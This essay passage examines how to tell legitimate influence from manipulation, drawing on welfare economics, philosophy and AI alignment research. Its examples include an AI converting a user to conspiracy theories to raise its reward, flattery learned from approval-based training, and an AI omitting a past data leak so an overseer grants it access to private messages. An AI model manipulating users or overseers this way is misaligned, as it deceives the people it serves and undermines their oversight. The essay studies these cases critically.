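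4. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent. Since neither option is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

So even a perfect reasoner's choice could depend on where the cake is. If a truly rational person must rank every pair of options, as someone might object, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and we would learn nothing from it about what Joe wanted.

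Defenders of purification deny that it requires an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. This makes purification less psychologically strange, but knowing that two of her preferences conflict doesn't show which one she should give up. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues concede that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom they had criticised, doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

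The argument about Joe is convincing for choices where reasons don't settle which option is better. It doesn't show that this is true of every choice, and Infante and colleagues accept that people who overpay for identical electricity are making a mistake. The same limit applies to McKenzie and colleagues' argument that framing effects needn't be mistakes.

### Trusting some choices more than others

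In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to judge what is good for people only by their choices, without appealing to hidden preferences. Roughly, they count option x as better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose one person values the mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser. In both roles, she prefers the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug, so those rankings are clear. Offered $5, she keeps the mug as a seller but takes the money as a chooser, so this rule doesn't rank the two. Her preference is uncertain only between $3.12 and $7.12, where her choices conflict.

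The rule never overrules a choice, but it becomes less useful as people become easier to influence. If presenting two options in a new way reverses someone's choice between them, the rule can no longer rank those options. If an AI could get people to choose either option in any pair by changing the wording, the rule could no longer be used to judge which options were better for them.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements, such as excluding choices people made while misunderstanding their options. Few people would object to that. It's harder to decide whether to exclude choices someone made when she was hungry, or after an AI had flattered her. That depends on which influences are acceptable, which was the original question.

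*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the conflict as an impossibility result. When people's choices depend on context, a standard of welfare can't both ignore context and always respect those choices.

### Does the influence work through reasons?

Philosophers who study manipulation mostly look at how an influence works rather than how far it moves someone from an earlier preference. This lets them object to an influence without knowing what the person would otherwise have thought.

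According to one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The standard example is a subliminal message to drink Coke, which assumes that such messages work as well as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that few real cases are so extreme. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it, but most people would still say she was manipulated.

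Under a weaker version of the test, an influence informs someone if it works by giving her relevant considerations that she can assess. A bus timetable does this, but a subliminal message doesn't. Framing is harder to classify because the same sentence could inform one patient and bypass another's reasoning. When a surgeon quotes a survival rate, one patient may reasonably take a hint from the wording, while another may just feel better on hearing the word "survival".

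Infante and colleagues would object to describing ordinary psychology as interference with a person's real reasoning, because that again assumes a rational agent underneath. The weaker test can avoid this assumption, because we can say that a timetable is relevant to catching a bus without supposing that the traveller has a complete set of hidden preferences.

### Is the influence hidden?

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. It means intentionally influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides, in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They argue that people can take a known influence into account, but a hidden one leaves them not understanding why they acted as they did.

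On this definition, nutrition labels aren't manipulative, but putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because it relies on customers not thinking about where the food is. Susser and colleagues add that it might still be justified if the benefit is large enough. Sunstein, who has long defended such arrangements, proposed a right against manipulation in 2025 and applied it to both AI and nudges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

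Nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss but still seem manipulative, which is an obvious objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence. Susser and colleagues reply that such tactics are usually failed attempts at hidden influence. That is plausible for some guilt trips but not for nagging, which nobody tries to hide. *Interpersonal Manipulation* also rejects the hidden-influence account because of counterexamples. Hidden influence may be only one common form of manipulation.

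*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that researchers need to test whether manipulative technology actually reduces people's autonomy. That seems right, because calling a website's design manipulative doesn't show how much control its users have lost.

The requirement of intention fits AI poorly, because training on approval can make a model more flattering even if neither the model nor its developers intend this, and the flattery affects users either way. It may be better to ask whether people notice the influence, and whether it would still work if they did. The answers can differ. Few people in the experiments noticed the AI writing assistants' slant, but telling people about it didn't measurably reduce its effect.

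### Would the person accept how her view changed?

In 1991, the philosopher John Christman proposed a test that looks at a desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance did not come from something that inhibits self-reflection.
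- Her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

A woman who disliked opera but came to love it after a friend explained it to her would probably pass the test, while someone who discovered that her opinion came from a forged document probably wouldn't. The test doesn't require a settled opinion at the start, so it suits constructed preferences well.

However, people can be glad of what they have become and still object to how it happened. A man might be grateful that he speaks French but resent the school that forced him to learn it. He would fail the test even though he fully endorses his desire to speak French.

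A bigger problem is that an influence can also change how someone judges influences. A person who has joined a cult may describe her recruitment as the best thing that ever happened to her. The second condition should rule this out, but applying it requires knowing what inhibits self-reflection. In an experiment, researchers could ask people both before and after the influence whether they would accept a change that came about in that way. They should be suspicious if people say yes only afterwards.

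### When an AI can change what its users want

AI researchers have run into the same problem. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. It isn't clear which request the assistant should follow. If developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than getting her to eat well.

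Carroll and colleagues model this as a series of steps in which the AI's actions can change how the person scores its later ones:

total score = R_θ0(action 0) + R_θ1(action 1) + R_θ2(action 2) + …

Here θ is the person's state of mind at each step, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R is the score she gives an action in that state. In an ordinary model of this kind, R stays the same. When R can change, someone has to decide which of her scores count.

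In their main example, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he scores this −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each action, showing him conspiracy theories three times totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he would have hated the idea beforehand.

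Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring the AI and find a problem with each:

| How to score the AI | Attraction | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| By the person's preferences at each moment | She is the one living through it | The AI benefits from making her easier to please |
| By her final preferences | People often judge better in hindsight | The AI can do anything that she ends up approving of |
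| By her initial preferences | The AI gains nothing directly by changing them | It may stop her from changing her mind |
| By the preferences she would have had without the AI | She can still develop | The AI has no reason to help her develop further, and may still influence her |
| By her preferences at each moment, but without letting the AI alter how they develop | It rules out influence | The AI may be able to do very little |
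| One step at a time | The AI ignores future gains from influence | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| By one set of preferences chosen as correct | It gives a definite answer | Someone has to choose them |
| By requiring that she is no worse off than without the AI, according to every set of preferences she might come to have | No version of her loses | Often the AI can only do nothing |

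Using a person's initial preferences can harm the person as well as freeze the preferences, even if it seems the safest option. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet but hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because it still scores his life by his original ambition.

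They suggest that RLHF, as usually done, resembles scoring by final preferences, because labellers judge an answer after reading it. If the answer flattered or misled them, their judgment already reflects that.

To say that an AI has influenced someone, we need a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues use the way that person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. This comparison is possible even if the person had no fixed preferences. But they acknowledge that "doing nothing" can be hard to define, and the baseline needn't be a good standard. Someone who picked up conspiracy theories from an AI might otherwise have picked them up from a neighbour.

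Their examples are simple and show only that each method can fail, not how often it would in practice. They also point out that the same numbers could describe an influence most people would welcome. Suppose that instead of conspiracy theories, the AI plays Bob difficult music, which he hates at first and later loves. The scores could still be −100 and +100, so no formula that uses only these scores can separate education from manipulation. We also need to know how the AI changed his mind, which the tests for manipulation examine.

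Christman's test depends on what people think about changes in their own preferences, which Carroll and colleagues' model doesn't directly represent. They list this as a limitation. They also see a trade-off. An AI system that does only what is unambiguously good may do very little, but allowing it to do more requires difficult judgments about which influences are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another without having solved this problem.

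### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target. They describe a choice in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several values, such as honesty and kindness, weighs those values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. An AI that learns only her final preference learns little about why she has it, and may guess badly what she would prefer when the situation changes.

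"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning an AI with the norms of its role instead of with human preferences. For a general assistant, this means behaving as a good assistant should, without assuming it knows what someone wants. If a person faces a hard choice between careers, it helps them understand the options without pushing them towards the one it considers best. It lets their values change through exploration and reflection, and doesn't manipulate those values.

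Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. When labellers say which of two answers is more helpful or truthful, they apply a standard for good answers rather than report what they personally want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also look for a way to remove an AI's incentive to influence people. An AI that tries to collect high scores across all its tasks has a reason to persuade users to give it easier instructions. The researchers suggest building an AI that ranks outcomes within each task but has no preference between one set of tasks and another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this on a large scale.

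Norms have a practical advantage over preferences because people can discuss them in public and settle them before an AI influences any particular decision. Anthropic took this approach in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026. The document rules out exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing people's reasoning, and says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

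But a norm against manipulation is useful only if people can tell what counts as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. The people who write the norms also construct some of their judgments as they go, so an AI that helped word the norms could influence them too.

### Three cases

Suppose an overseer has to decide whether an AI system may read users' private messages in order to serve them better. She could come to say yes in three ways:

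- Altered answer: she marks "no", but the software secretly changes it to "yes" and shows it to her as her own answer.
- Disclosed default: the form arrives with "yes" already ticked, and a note explains that this may influence her.
- One-sided argument: the AI gives her accurate reasons to say yes, but leaves out a past leak of users' messages that it expects would put her off.

| | Does it give her relevant reasons? | Is it hidden? | Would she accept how it worked? |
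|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answer | It gives her a false one | Yes | Probably not |
| Disclosed default | Perhaps, if she takes it as advice | No | It depends why she kept it |
| One-sided argument | Yes, but not all of them | The omission is | It depends what she expected |

All three tests count against the altered answer. The overseer may reason sensibly from the record in front of her, since a real past answer would be good evidence of her view. But the record is false, the influence works only because she doesn't know that, and she would probably be angry to find out. We can conclude this without knowing her true opinion, or whether she had one. Bernheim and Rangel's approach could also exclude her new answer, since she gave it while misinformed.

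It's harder to say what should happen if she learns about the change and still wants to say yes. Perhaps she had never thought much about the question, and found good arguments while defending the false answer. She would then have good reason to keep an opinion she reached through a bad process. The experimenters who altered people's political answers didn't ask for their opinions again after revealing the trick, so we don't know how often people would keep the new answer.

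The tests give different results for the disclosed default. It isn't manipulative by Susser and colleagues' definition, because it isn't hidden. But if the overseer leaves the box ticked because she is tired, the default has given her no reason to say yes. It has given her a reason if she takes it as advice from someone who knows more, though whether that reason is good depends on who ticked the box. Her employer could learn more by asking her again with neither box ticked. If she still said yes, and not just to match her first answer, the default probably mattered little.

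The tests' results differ most for a one-sided argument, because everything the AI says is true and relevant. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that such an argument can still be manipulative. In his example, Anna wants to persuade Bob of her view on abortion. She deliberately leaves out some facts about foetal development that he would count against her view, because she thinks they would mislead him.

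Breakey calls this rational manipulation if Anna sincerely believes her conclusion and Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to hold things back. It fails his "sunlight test" because it works only if Bob doesn't know she is doing it. It isn't rational manipulation if Anna just puts her best arguments first, or leaves something out because she has run out of time. Nor is it if Bob knows he is talking to a salesperson or a politician, since he can look for the other side himself.

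So an AI's one-sided argument is easier to defend if the overseer knows its job is to argue for one side. But many people expect balanced advice from an assistant, and most users of the slanted writing assistants thought they were getting it. Breakey's definition, like Susser and colleagues', depends on the persuader's state of mind, and it may be hard to establish whether an AI believes its conclusion or leaves something out on purpose. The overseer's expectations and the effect of the omission don't depend on the AI's state of mind. Her colleagues could check that effect by telling her about the leak and asking whether she still says yes.

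They can do this only if they know about the leak. When the AI has read far more than any of its overseers, they may need another source to find out what it left out, such as a second AI whose job is to argue the other side.
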